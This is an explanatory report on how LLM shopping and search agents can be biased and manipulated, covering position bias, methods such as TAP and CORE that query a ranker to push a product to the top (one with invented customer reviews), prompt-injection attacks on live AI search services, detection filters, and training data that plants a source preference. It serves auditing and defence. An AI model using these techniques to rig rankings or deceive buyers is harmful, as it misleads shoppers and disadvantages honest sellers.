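When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the final release, the model's product choices changed along with its preference between rows. With the same products on the page, one Fitbit watch's share of purchases fell by 25 percentage points and a Kenmore washing machine's fell by 26. The best-selling office lamp and the best-selling toilet paper also changed.

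A preference can also drift without an announced update. Between early August and late September 2025, the top row's predicted share of Gemini 2.5 Flash's purchases rose from 59% to 66% on the same test. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant drift.

*A behavioral benchmark for LLM booking agents* shows how widely position bias varies between models. It gave 28 models choices between two booking options. Five small models chose by position so consistently that price, stars, review scores and brand made almost no difference. Mistral 7B, for example, chose the same position 99.5% of the time. Most Qwen3 models chose the first option only about 20% of the time, while Gemma 3 models chose it 60% to 65% of the time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were close to 50%.

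Claude Haiku 4.5's result also shows that a model can have a bias in one task but not in another. When the model judged text summaries in *BayesJudge*, it favoured the second position in almost every case where order mattered. An auditor can't assume that a model is safe as a buyer because it is safe as a judge, or the reverse.

If a model always picks the listing in the same position, a seller gains nothing by improving its listing, and the platform alone decides which one sells. The booking benchmark excludes such models from its preference analysis because any apparent response to price or brand would be noise.

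### What sellers gained from new wording

The test of the mousepad title was one of 24. Allouah and colleagues picked one product at random from each of the eight categories, had GPT-4.1 rewrite its title, and tested the new title with each of the three buying agents. The average gain was 2.7 points with Claude Sonnet 4, 4.8 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.6 with GPT-4.1.

Only six of the 24 gains were statistically significant:

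| Product | Buying agent | Gain in share, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Phone cover | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 |
| Mousepad | GPT-4.1 | 21.8 |
| Office lamp | GPT-4.1 | 16.3 |
| Toilet paper | Claude Sonnet 4 | 15.4 |
| Phone cover | Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.0 |
| Toothpaste | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.0 |

These six results account for nearly all of the average gain. If the averages weight every category equally, the other 18 changes average only about 0.6 points each. Most edits did little, so a seller with a single attempt would probably have gained too little to matter.

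The averages are also a poor guide to how another product would fare. Allouah and colleagues report standard errors of 1.3 to 1.4 points, which make all three averages significant, but errors this small can only reflect chance variation in purchases of the eight products tested. For GPT-4.1, two of those products gained a lot and the other six gained about one point on average. If we treat the eight as a sample of products in general, the standard error is at least 3 points, and GPT-4.1's average gain of 5.6 points is no longer significant at the 5% level.

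A larger study should therefore add products before it adds trials. It should also let the seller try several titles and keep the best.

### How agents compare with human shoppers

People also buy more from the top of a page, so a shopper may want to know whether delegating to an agent makes this worse. ACES had no human participants, so Allouah and colleagues compare its results with earlier research. They find that agents respond to price in broadly the same way as people. A 1% price increase reduces sales of a product with a small share by 1.6% to 2.2%.

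In *Does Rank Still Matter?*, Wadi and Ma (2026) make a more direct comparison. They ran 7,000 shopping sessions with five models at different levels of reasoning effort and compared the results with field data on human consumers. Their agents had to decide which listings to inspect before choosing one, whereas agents in ACES see all the information from the start.

Separating these steps matters because position can affect either one. If an agent inspects a listing 60% of the time and buys it in a quarter of those cases, the listing gets 15% of purchases. Moving it to a position where the agent inspects it 90% of the time raises this to 22.5%, even if the agent compares the inspected products without bias.

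Wadi and Ma found that agents inspected more listings than people did. Both were less likely to inspect listings further down, but the effect was smaller for agents. Unlike people, the agents tended to skip the middle of the list most. Researchers call this pattern "lost in the middle" and have also seen it when language models read long texts.

Position affected the final choice mainly when the models used little reasoning effort. More effort reduced the disadvantage of middle positions in every model that showed one. Wadi and Ma conclude that displayed attributes may matter more than placement when agents do the searching.

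This is consistent with the large position effects in ACES, whose agents ran without extended reasoning, but those effects may overstate the bias of an agent that reasons at length. A shopping service that cuts reasoning to save time or money may make its agent easier to steer, so an audit should use the same reasoning setting as the live service.

An agent's bias could be easier to exploit than a human's even if it is no larger. Affonso (2026) argues in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* that people differ, so a trick that works on one shopper fails on the next, while a widely used agent responds the same way across millions of purchases. Adversaries have this advantage while one model dominates, but it shrinks when shoppers use several models with different preferences, like the three in ACES.

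### When platform and sellers exploit the same agent

A platform may learn by trial and error that selling the top places raises its income, while sellers learn that persuasive wording raises their sales. Affonso simulates a market in which both learn at the same time. He calls the result "vertical tacit collusion". It is vertical because the platform and its sellers are at different levels of the market, and tacit because they never communicate. He argues that antitrust law, which usually relies on evidence of coordination, would be hard to apply to it.

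The market has one platform, six sellers of different quality and one shopping agent. No language model takes part. The agent is a formula that gives each product a utility of

U = α × quality − β × price + B

where α and β are the weights on quality and price, and B is the total effect of the agent's biases. B includes bonuses for a high position, an endorsement, persuasive wording and a decoy, which is an inferior option that makes another product look better. Wording earns a larger bonus in a more visible place. The agent then chooses with the same kind of probabilities as in a conditional logit.

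In each of 20,000 rounds, the platform decides how much the ranking depends on payments instead of quality, which products to endorse, and whether to use a decoy. Each seller picks one of four levels of persuasive wording and one of three bids for a better place in the ranking. The platform and sellers use Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and increasingly selects the most profitable ones. The shopper's benefit is the quality of the purchased product minus its price.

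| Who learns | Shopper's benefit | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.303 | |
| Sellers only | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Platform only | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| Platform and sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

The separate effects of the sellers and the platform add up to a loss of 17.4%, but the actual loss is 19.7 points larger. When only the sellers learn, shoppers benefit, because in this market better sellers earn more per sale and can afford more persuasive wording, which leads the agent towards better products. Once the platform sells places, sellers of poor products can buy the top ones, and the worst seller's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

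Affonso also tested a fixed ranking rule, letting only the sellers learn. Their learning helped shoppers when payments made up 67% of the ranking or less, but cut shoppers' benefit by 69% when payments alone decided the ranking. He describes this as a switch with no middle range, but he tested no values between 67% and 100%, so the change could be more gradual.

The simulation mixes measured biases with assumptions:

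| Part of the simulation | Basis |
|---|---|
| Preference for high positions | Measured in language models, including the ACES agents, then converted to the simulation's scale |
| Effect of decoys | Shifts of 20% to 30% seen in human choices |
| Effect of persuasive wording | Research shows that models respond to it; the four levels are assumed |
| Sellers' quality and costs | Assumed, with profit margins modelled on consumer electronics |
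| How the platform and sellers learn | Assumed, with settings from research on price collusion |
| Biases that add up in one formula | Assumed |

The conversion of position bias is the weakest part of Affonso's argument. Affonso states that the ACES results imply position effects 8 to 10 times larger than the variation in quality and price, but the ACES coefficients don't support this ratio if ratings are a fair guide to quality. A lead of a quarter of a star is enough to offset the whole advantage of the top row with Claude Sonnet 4, and an eighth of a star is enough with GPT-4.1. ACES randomly changed the rating of a product rated 4.5 by as much as 0.4 stars, which is more than either lead.

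This matters because position bias alone produced a 29.4% loss in the simulation, most of the total. The harm to real shoppers could be much smaller than 37%. Affonso reports that the effect survived 82 variations of the simulation and disappeared only when he removed the agent's biases, but such checks can't show whether the starting values were realistic.

The idea that placement amplifies wording is more plausible than the size of the harm. It follows from the conditional logit even without an extra term for wording in visible places. For example, a new title with a coefficient of 0.5 would raise a product's predicted share from 4.3% to 6.9% in GPT-4.1's bottom-right place, and from 37.4% to 49.6% in the top-left. The same edit gains almost five times as many sales in the top-left, so a seller who buys that place also has more reason to work on the wording.

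An auditor can test the combination on a real agent with four versions of the same shop. The products appear in order of quality or in order of payment, each time with the original or the edited descriptions. If L is the shopper's average loss compared with the version that ranks by quality and keeps the original text, the extra harm from the combination is

L(both) − L(payment order) − L(edited text)

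In the simulation this is 37.1 − 27.0 + 9.6, or 19.7 points. To measure it on a real agent, the auditor needs products of known quality, because sales figures alone aren't enough to tell whether the shopper ended up worse off.

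## Testing whether rewritten descriptions rise in a model's ranking

When a shopper asks an AI search service for a gaming keyboard, a search engine retrieves perhaps ten product pages, and a language model reads them and ranks its recommendations. Sellers usually write the descriptions on these pages. Editing a description to make the product rank higher is a form of generative engine optimization (GEO).

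In tests of such listwise judging, the effect of editing an item has ranged from almost no movement to first place in 80% of cases. Differences in test setup probably explain much of this gap.

### Measuring a change in rank

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description under the same conditions. The researchers took 83 lists of seven to ten items, mostly products, from five existing datasets. Each of the 729 items served once as the target, and each method edited only the target's description. The main ranker was Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 14B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o-mini also ranked the lists. To reduce position bias, each model ranked every list in the same ten random orders before and after the edit, and the researchers used the target's median rank.

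The normalised rank gain is

(r_b − r_a)/(L − 1)

where r_b is the target's rank before the edit, r_a its rank afterwards and L the length of the list. If an item rises from eighth to third in a list of ten, its gain is (8 − 3)/9, or 0.56. Moving from last to first gives a gain of 1, and falling gives a negative one.

An item that starts near the top has little room to rise. Because every item takes a turn as the target, even a method that always moved the target to first place would average only about 0.5.

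### What an adversary needs to know

Three of the 15 methods use the ranking model's weights. In each, a program calculates how changes to a short string of text would affect the ranking, improves the string over hundreds of steps and adds it to the description. Each program uses its own version of the ranking prompt, because even an adversary who has the weights would normally not know the platform's instructions.

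In ten methods, GPT-4o-mini rewrites the description in a fixed style, such as a more authoritative one, without access to the ranker. Another method prompts a model once for a persuasive addition. The last method, a search program called TAP, submits several additions to the deployed ranker, keeps those that rank best and builds on them for up to five rounds.

The table shows the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the ranker. The averages give each dataset equal weight.

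| Method | What the adversary can use | Average gain | Targets moved to first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three string optimisers | Weights, but not the prompt | 0.013 to 0.031 | 0–10% |
| One request for persuasive text | Neither | 0.053 | 7% |
| Six strongest rewriting styles | Neither | 0.079 to 0.125 | 9–22% |
| Four other rewriting styles | Neither | −0.01 to 0.02 | 1–4% |
| TAP | Ranks from the deployed system | 0.179 | 24% |

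In a list of ten, TAP raised its targets by 1.6 places on average, while the string optimisers gained 0.3 places or less. TAP gained more than three times as much as the single request for persuasive text, which used the same writing model, so the extra gain came from the ranker's feedback. TAP needed an average of 74 rankings per target. It chose its additions using two random orders of the list, but the final measurement used ten orders, which limits how much lucky scores could inflate the result.

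The best rewriting style, Content Improvement, combines several others and gained 0.125. TAP's lead over it was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. A seller who picked one of the ten styles at random would gain only about 0.06, so part of the benefit comes from knowing which style works.

TAP had access to its text's rankings under the deployed prompt, while the string optimisers were run on a different prompt, so their poor result doesn't show that a model's weights are useless to an adversary. Nimase and colleagues acknowledge that the optimisers might catch up if they were run on the deployed prompt. Two members of the team helped develop one of the optimisers, so the team has no obvious reason to make them look weak.

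The methods ranked in much the same order on all four models, but the size of the gains varied. Content Improvement gained 0.279 with Mistral 7B and 0.082 with GPT-4o-mini. Additions that TAP found by querying Llama gained 0.160 with Qwen2.5 14B, 0.187 with Mistral 7B and 0.096 with GPT-4o-mini, so an adversary could develop additions on a free model and use them on another. But all four models received the same prompt, so it is less clear how well this would work on a service with unknown instructions.

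### How the evaluation script changes the result

Nimase and colleagues also took one set of texts edited by StealthRank, one of the string optimisers, and scored it twice with the same ranking model. The average gain was 0.25 under StealthRank's own evaluation script and 0.05 under the shared conditions. On one dataset, the gain fell from 0.43 to 0.03.

The two scripts worded the request differently, listed the products in different formats and used different markers to separate instructions from other text. The shared script also took the median over ten orders. The researchers didn't test these differences one at a time, so the cause of the fivefold drop is unknown. The strings may have worked only with the prompt for which the program built them. If so, an adversary who knew the platform's prompt might gain far more than the first row of the table shows.

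The measured gain also depends on the datasets and how they are weighted. RAF, another string optimiser, gained 0.18 on the largest dataset but lowered the target's rank on two others. Its average gain is 0.026 when datasets are weighted equally and 0.097 when targets are weighted equally.

These differences are another reason to test with the live system's exact prompt and list format. Items in the same list are ranked against each other, so the uncertainty interval should come from resampling whole lists, as in this benchmark.

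### Why CORE reports 80%

CORE is a method for writing additions that move a product to the top of a list. Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3 in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*. They chose 200 products in each of 15 categories, searched for each on Amazon and gave the model the top ten results. Without an addition, the tenth result never reached the model's top five. With the best kind of addition, that product reached first place in 80.3% of cases and the top three in 86.6%.

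The program writes an argument for the target product, adds it to the description and has the model rank the ten products. If the result differs too much from the desired ranking, the program revises the argument and tries again. One version of the argument explains step by step why a buyer would choose the product. Another presents the same reasoning as a made-up customer review, so an honest seller couldn't use it.

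The two studies differ in almost every part of the test:

| | Nimase and colleagues | Jin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking models | Three small open models and GPT-4o-mini | Four large commercial models |
| Target | Every item in turn | Always the last search result |
| Order of the list | Ten random orders | The search engine's order |
| Ranking prompt | Hidden from every method except TAP | In use while the program tests its arguments |
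| Measure | Average share of the list climbed | Share of targets in first place |
| Best possible result | About 0.5 | 100% |

The choice of target and measure explains part of the gap. If CORE's targets started in last place, moving 80.3% of them to first would give a rank gain of at least 0.80, which no method could achieve when every item takes a turn as the target. But only 32% of targets finished first with TAP, the closest equivalent to CORE, and that includes some of the 9% that started there.

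The results for CORE's weakest kind of addition suggest that the conditions also differ in other ways. This addition is a string built with the weights of Llama 3.1 8B, which stands in for the commercial model. Such strings moved targets to first place about a third of the time in CORE's tests, but similar strings did so for at most 10% of targets in the other study. Either the large commercial models were easier to steer or CORE's set-up favoured the adversary.

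In *SCI-Defense*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) reran CORE's published program with GPT-4o-mini as both writer and ranker. The invented reviews moved the target to first place in 55.6% of cases, and the step-by-step arguments did so in 32.8%. Three of the four researchers also worked on CORE, so an error in using the program is unlikely. GPT-4o-mini's rankings were the hardest to change in the 15-method comparison, and the model may also write weaker arguments than the larger models. The new test also included some general-information questions, for which the target often ranked well without any edit.

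CORE's program stops when the model returns a ranking close enough to the target. If the reported rank comes from the same model call that triggered the stop, some of the successes are luck and would disappear if the model ranked the items again.

### Rewriting that fails or cancels out

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) found that most rewriting does not move a document up in a model's citations. The study tested ten styles, including the combined Content Improvement, on product recommendations and question answering. It used more than 1,900 queries and 16,000 documents from six areas, such as retail goods, books and news, and measured how many places earlier the model cited a document after the rewrite.

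With GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, only three combinations of style and area showed a significant gain. The largest gain was 0.36 places, for retail descriptions that began with a summary written for a language model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the ranker, no combination showed a significant gain, and all ten styles lowered the average rank of retail products.

This average combines larger movements in both directions. The summary left the rank unchanged in 61.0% of cases, raised it in 26.2% and lowered it in 12.8%. A seller who can observe the result could restore the old text whenever the new one ranks lower, and so gain more than the average.

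Placement mattered much more than wording, as it did with the shopping agents in the mock shop. Moving a retail product to the start of the text that GPT-4o-mini read raised the product's ranking by an average of 2.77 places, almost eight times the gain from the best rewrite. A seller may therefore do better by improving its rank in the ordinary search engine that selects and orders the pages.

The three studies that tested such styles disagree, even though all of them used GPT-4o-mini to rank the rewritten descriptions. In the 15-method comparison, Content Improvement had a gain of 0.082, or about 0.7 places in a list of ten, but Puerto and colleagues measured gains between −0.04 and 0.18 places. Yu and colleagues tried nine individual styles on the last product in each list, which reached the top three in 7% to 9% of cases, compared with 7.1% without a rewrite. The studies used different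 data, prompts and measures, any of which could explain the disagreement.

The choice of measure also explains why the first study of GEO reached more optimistic conclusions. Aggarwal and colleagues, who introduced the term, mainly counted how many words of the answer were about the edited source. Puerto and colleagues point out that a model can write more about a source without citing it any earlier.

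Even a rewrite that works becomes less useful as competitors copy it. Puerto and colleagues applied the same style to between one and ten documents in a list and found that the average gain per document using it fell steadily towards zero. The average gain must be zero once every document uses the style, but it had already begun to shrink when only a few did.

Sellers may still feel forced to rewrite their descriptions, because refusing can leave them behind competitors who do. According to Puerto and colleagues, Nestaas and colleagues found a prisoner's dilemma when sellers use hidden instructions instead of better wording, in which each seller gains by attacking but all would be better off if nobody did.

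### Attacks on live services

In all four studies, the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the model. A live service first has to find the page, and it may shorten or filter the page before the model reads it.

Two earlier teams did attack live services. Nimase and colleagues report that Pfrommer and colleagues used a tree search like TAP's to develop attacks on product rankings, which also worked on commercial AI search engines. Yu and colleagues report that Nestaas and colleagues manipulated deployed search products, in some cases to push a competitor down.

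Both teams used prompt injection. Their attacks show that a seller's page can change what a live assistant recommends, but they are weaker evidence that rewording a truthful description would have the same effect. They also don't show how often real companies try it.

To test a live assistant, an auditor could publish two versions of a page for an invented product and compare how often the assistant recommends each. Using an invented product avoids misleading real shoppers or harming a competitor.

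### What filters catch and what they leave

A platform can try to detect manipulated descriptions before the model ranks them. Nimase and colleagues tested three kinds of filter. One looks for promotional words and phrases from a fixed list, such as "top choice". Another uses perplexity to find unnatural text. The third asks Qwen2.5 14B whether a description contains material meant to influence a ranking rather than inform a buyer.

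Perplexity distinguished only the optimised strings from ordinary text. Additions and rewrites by a language model usually had lower perplexity than the original descriptions, so a filter that flags high perplexity would miss them.

The table shows the residual gain, which is the advantage an adversary keeps despite a defence. The researchers calculated it by replacing every flagged description with its original version. The keyword filter and the model-based filter each flagged about 6% of unedited descriptions, and the two together flagged 10%.

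| Method | Gain without a filter | Share flagged by the model | Gain after the model | Gain after keywords | Gain after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, Llama 3.1 8B as writer | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.098 | 0.054 |
| TAP, Qwen2.5 14B as writer | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.095 | 0.081 |
| Content Improvement | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.007 |
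| Authoritative style | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.047 | 0.043 |

The share of edits a filter flags can be a poor measure of how much protection it gives. The model flagged 31% of the Content Improvement texts but removed only 14% of their gain, because most of the texts it flagged had not raised the target's rank. The keyword filter removed 88% of the gain from the same texts. An adversary that knew or guessed the listed words could probably avoid the keyword filter by leaving them out.

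The filter's AUROC, a common summary of its quality, was also high for Content Improvement. It was 0.91, meaning that a randomly chosen edited text had a 91% chance of getting a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen original. But a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that the filter will work well in practice, because it covers every possible threshold and a platform has to choose one that doesn't flag too many honest sellers.

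A threshold that works for one catalogue may fail on another. When the researchers set the model's threshold to flag 5% of the originals in four datasets, it flagged 43% of the originals in the fifth. The fifth contains only 30 descriptions, so the exact figure is uncertain, but it is still far above 5%.

### A filter for persuasive arguments

SCI-Defense, a system by Yu and colleagues, looks for the kind of argument that CORE adds. A judge model scores each description from 0 to 1 on each of five tactics: appeals to authority, claims of popularity, artificial urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories or reasoning that lead the reader to a verdict. Two simpler checks look for unnatural strings and exaggerated relevance. The system moves any flagged listing to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason.

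The five scores combine into

S = max(Σ w_j × s_j, b)

where s_j is the score for each device and the weights w_j add up to 1. If the highest of the five scores, m, is at least 0.65, then b is 0.5 + 0.6 × (m − 0.65). Otherwise b is zero. The system flags a listing when S reaches 0.55. A listing that scores 0.8 for attacking competitors and zero on everything else gets 0.59 and fails, while one that scores 0.5 on all five gets 0.50 and passes. Strong use of one device is therefore riskier for an adversary than moderate use of several.

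The system caught 89.6% of CORE's step-by-step arguments and 96.2% of its invented reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of 5,754 unedited texts. It also blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had moved a target into the top three. It caught almost all of the arguments and reviews written for Amazon products, but only 50% of the arguments and 77% of the reviews in passages from the web, where the arguments sounded less like advertising.

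The typical attacked description had 4,444 characters, compared with 1,240 for an honest one, so a simple length limit caught 87% of the arguments and 80% of the reviews, with about the same rate of false alarms. Yu and colleagues then shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions. The limit no longer caught them, but only 17.5% to 19% of targets reached the top three, compared with 51% before. SCI-Defense hardly reduced the remaining successes at its usual threshold.

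Detection was much worse for ordinary GEO rewrites:

| Rewrite | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| Added quotations | 69.8% |
| Added citations | 12.7% |
| Added statistics | 2.7% |
| Authoritative style | 2.1% |
| Repeated keywords | 1.9% |

Yu and colleagues class all five as manipulation because each invents or exaggerates something. Puerto and colleagues, like Nimase and colleagues, call the first four "white-hat", meaning legitimate optimisation. A real test result may help the buyer, but a language model given only the old description has no source for a new statistic or expert quotation.

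Paraphrasing every description before the ranking stopped 35 of the 51 rewrites that had reached the top three, while SCI-Defense stopped 10. But paraphrasing also changes every honest listing. In a test on CORE's attacks, it pushed 4.0% of honest items out of the top three, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

The results may overstate the system's performance. GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged the attacks, so it may have recognised its own way of arguing, although GPT-4o did about as well at judging them. No attack was a full attempt to defeat the filter by someone who knew its rules. The system is in commercial use at TopCited.ai, which the paper lists among its affiliations.

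### How many flags are right

Even with a false-alarm rate of 1.2%, most of the listings a filter flags can be honest if manipulation is rare. If one listing in a hundred is manipulated, 10,000 listings include 100 manipulated ones, and a filter that detects 89.6% of them flags about 90. It also flags 1.2% of the 9,900 honest listings, or about 119. Only about 43% of the 209 flagged listings are therefore manipulated.

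In general, the share of correct flags is

p × d/(p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of listings that are manipulated, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The table uses d = 89.6% and f = 1.2%.

| Manipulated listings | Correct flags |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in 100 | 43% |
| 1 in 10 | 89% |

Raising the detection rate hardly helps when manipulation is rare. With a detection rate of 96.2%, as for CORE's invented reviews, 45% of flags would be correct. Lowering the threshold to catch more attacks reduces the share of correct flags. At the more sensitive setting that Yu and colleagues tested, the system caught 95.8% of the step-by-step arguments but also flagged 2.5% of honest texts, so only 28% of flags would be correct.

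Reducing false alarms would help much more. Without the score for appeals to authority, SCI-Defense caught just as many of CORE's attacks but flagged only 0.5% of honest texts, which would raise the share of correct flags to 64%. Yu and colleagues kept this score because it is meant to catch other attacks, such as invented endorsements.

The general-purpose model filter in the comparison of 15 methods does far worse on this test. It flagged 60% of the TAP additions written by Llama and 6% of the originals. If one listing in a hundred contained such an addition, about 9% of the listings it flagged would contain one.

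These errors matter because SCI-Defense moves flagged listings to the bottom. At a false-alarm rate of 1.2% per product, about one in nine lists of ten honest products would have at least one product wrongly demoted, if the errors are independent. A person should check each flag before SCI-Defense demotes the listing. The platform also needs to check a random sample of unflagged listings to estimate how much manipulation the filter misses.

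## Testing whether brand and source names outweigh merit

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a shopper who wanted a Star Wars shirt for under $50. Neither of two listings gave a price, and the agent chose Walmart's over eBay's, reasoning that Walmart's prices are typically low. A filter that checks product descriptions would not flag a listing that wins because it is on Walmart's website.

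An agent can reasonably consider a brand or source name, because the name can be evidence about things that a short listing leaves out, such as typical prices or reliability. But the agent may also follow the name even when better evidence is available. Someone with a poor product can exploit this preference by selling through a favoured site, paying a favoured publisher or imitating a favoured brand.

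### Matching items and rating their sources

Song and colleagues gave 12 models 4,822 requests for products, accommodation or research papers. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, but no developer's current flagship. Each model searched the web and received up to ten results, each with a title, an extract and a web address. It could not open the pages, and it selected every result that it judged to meet the request.

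A site's items may be selected often because they are better or appear higher in the list. To control for quality, another model judged which of the shopper's requirements each result met, without seeing web addresses or site names. The researchers then paired items from different sites that met the same requirements. To control for position, they rotated each list and compared the two items when each was in the same position. For example, if the agent selected the Walmart item when it was third in the list but not the eBay item when it was third, Walmart won. If it selected both or neither, they tied.

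Win rates can still mislead, because a site that mostly faces unpopular rivals will win more often. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each source s a rating β_s and finding the ratings that make all the observed results most probable. In the version with ties, the probabilities that source s beats source t, loses to it or ties with it are proportional to

exp(β_s), exp(β_t) and ν × exp((β_s + β_t)/2)

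where ν sets how common ties are. The ratings average zero. A source's preference score is the probability that it beats an average source minus the probability that it loses:

τ = (exp(β) − 1)/(exp(β) + 1 + ν × exp(β/2))

If β is 0.4 and ν is 2, the three terms are 1.49, 1 and 2.44. The source wins 30% of comparisons, loses 20% and ties 50%, so its score is 10 points.

All 12 models favoured some sources and avoided others in every kind of search. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the models for eight common sources.

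| Source | Search | Lowest score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart | Shopping | +11 | +25 |
| Amazon | Shopping | −6 | +27 |
| eBay | Shopping | −18 | +23 |
| Booking.com | Accommodation | +6 | +21 |
| Expedia | Accommodation | −21 | −3 |
| Facebook | Accommodation | −52 | −19 |
| arXiv | Scholarly | +16 | +34 |
| Medium | Scholarly | −26 | −5 |

The models mostly favour the same sources, so an adversary can often pick a favoured source without knowing which model will decide. Amazon and eBay are exceptions. GPT-5.4 nano avoided both, while GPT-5.6 Luna, from the same developer, favoured both.

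### When the worse item wins

Song and colleagues also tested whether a name can outweigh merit. They paired items that met the same requirements, except that the better item met one more. They counted the comparisons in which the agent selected exactly one of the two. The table gives the median across models and kinds of search.

| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Worse item won |
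|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Dispreferred | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Dispreferred | Preferred | 2% |

"Neutral" means only that the data showed no clear preference either way. The three rates had the same order in all 35 combinations of model and search with enough data.

A disliked source name hurt an item more than a favoured one helped. In the shopping tests, a better item from a neutral source lost to a worse one from a favoured source 35% of the time. A better item from a disliked source lost to a worse one from a neutral source 71% of the time. Both figures are medians calculated from the study's detailed results.

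The 68% figure comes from cases in which the dispreferred source had the better item. Among the comparisons counted, the preferred source had the better item almost four times as often. This suggests that the name was often a good indicator of which item was better, although the count excludes ties, which may affect the ratio.

### What the matching leaves open

Two items can meet the same requirements without being equally good. The judge agreed with people 85% to 89% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other, but it considered only what the request mentioned and the extract showed. Most models avoided six of the 20 most common sources in shopping: YouTube, Facebook, Pinterest, Reddit, Yahoo and Instagram. None of these is mainly a shop, so an agent trying to buy a product has good reason to avoid them. Ten models favoured Booking.com and six avoided Expedia, which is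 better evidence of bias because both sites sell hotel rooms.

The 68% figure is also partly circular. Song and colleagues called a source preferred because its items won in these runs, then used the same runs to count how often its worse items won. If those items had some merit that the judge missed, that merit would have raised both the source's overall wins and the count of wins by its worse items.

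Two further experiments partly address this doubt by changing the name while keeping the content the same. In the first, the researchers hid web addresses and site names in the text, then restored them. This raised the scores of preferred sources by 5.8 points on average and lowered those of dispreferred sources by 5.9. In nine of the 11 models tested, the address alone produced over 80% of the change. Common sources that the models clearly favoured or disfavoured typically scored 15 to 18 points above or below zero, so much of the preference probably remained when the names were hidden. The remaining preference could come from real differences in content or from models recognising a site by its style.

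In the second experiment, the agent had to choose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred source and one from a dispreferred source. Each pair appeared in both orders, with the original addresses and with the addresses swapped, so an agent that ignored the addresses would choose the item with the preferred source's address 50% of the time.

| Search | Lowest model | Median | Highest model |
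|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 60% | 70% | 82% |
| Accommodation | 51% | 56% | 62% |
| Scholarly | 54% | 57% | 61% |

Changing the displayed address while keeping the content the same had a statistically significant effect on the choices of all 12 models in shopping and scholarly search, and of nine of them in accommodation.

The name only had to break a tie here, so this does not prove that a name outweighs merit. The 68% figure involves items of unequal merit, but the researchers did not swap the names on those pairs. An auditor can test this by swapping the web addresses on pairs where one item meets one fewer requirement than the other. Both addresses should belong to the same kind of site, so that the swap does not make a shop's listing look like a social media post.

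### How training can create a source preference

If one source usually has the better item in a model's training data, the model may learn to trust the source instead of checking the item. Song and colleagues found that, among the 20 most common sources, those whose results met more requirements also had higher preference scores, with correlations of 0.78 in shopping, 0.60 in accommodation and 0.68 in scholarly search.

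The researchers then tried to create such a preference in three small models using direct preference optimization (DPO). This method trains a model on a better and a worse response to the same request, making the better one more probable. They used 5,000 pairs of products in which the better product met one more requirement than the other. They labelled the products with invented sources and varied how often a given source had the better one, then repeated the experiment with Amazon and three real competitors. The table shows how often the trained models chose a given source's product when both products met the same requirements.

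| How often the source had the better product in training | Invented source chosen | Amazon chosen |
|---|---|---|
| No training | About 50% | 53.7–62.7% |
| 50% | 49.4–51.0% | 49.7–51.9% |
| 80% | 70.1–75.1% | 78.0–82.5% |
| 20% | 24.5–28.5% | 17.7–25.3% |

In training, the source never determined which product was better, yet the models learned to use it. Balanced training also removed most of the existing preference for Amazon. The experiment shows that training can create a source preference, but it does not show that the 12 models acquired their preferences this way.

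A supplier of this kind of training data could also deliberately create a preference for its own products by choosing examples in which they are usually better. Each label could still be correct, as in the experiment.

### Filling in a missing price

Another possible cause, suggested by the shirt example, is that agents use their beliefs about a source to fill in missing facts. Song and colleagues tested this on pairs of products that met the same requirements, one from a preferred shop and one from a disfavored shop. In one version they added the same acceptable price to both products, and in two others they changed the agent's instructions. The table shows how often each agent chose the preferred shop.

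| Agent | Unchanged | Same price added | Told that the address says nothing about price | Told that the other shop is usually cheap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 68.8% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 51.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95.7% | 88.6% | 96.7% | 83.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 66.2% | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 96.4% | 93.6% | 97.7% | 73.9% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 87.6% | 59.3% | 87.5% | 75.8% |

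Adding the price removed at least half of the preference, measured as the lead over an even split, for Llama 3.1 8B and Tulu 3 8B. It removed less than a quarter for the other three agents, so the missing price explains little of their preference. Some of the rest may reflect real differences between the products.

Telling the agents that the address had no relation to price made almost no difference. Telling them that the shop they tended to avoid was usually cheap worked better, but it replaces one assumption with another that may be false. It also requires the principal to know in advance which shops the agent tends to avoid.

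### The same content under different names

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) tests how source names affect models' choices. Twelve models from 2024 and 2025 chose between two news stories, research papers or product offers with the same meaning but different sources. In a direct version, the models received only the sources and chose which was better. The researchers ranked the sources by how often each model chose them and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

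Models with strong preferences ranked the sources in similar ways. The smallest models had weaker preferences and agreed less with the others. Song and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, so the agreement is unlikely to be an artifact of one study's method.

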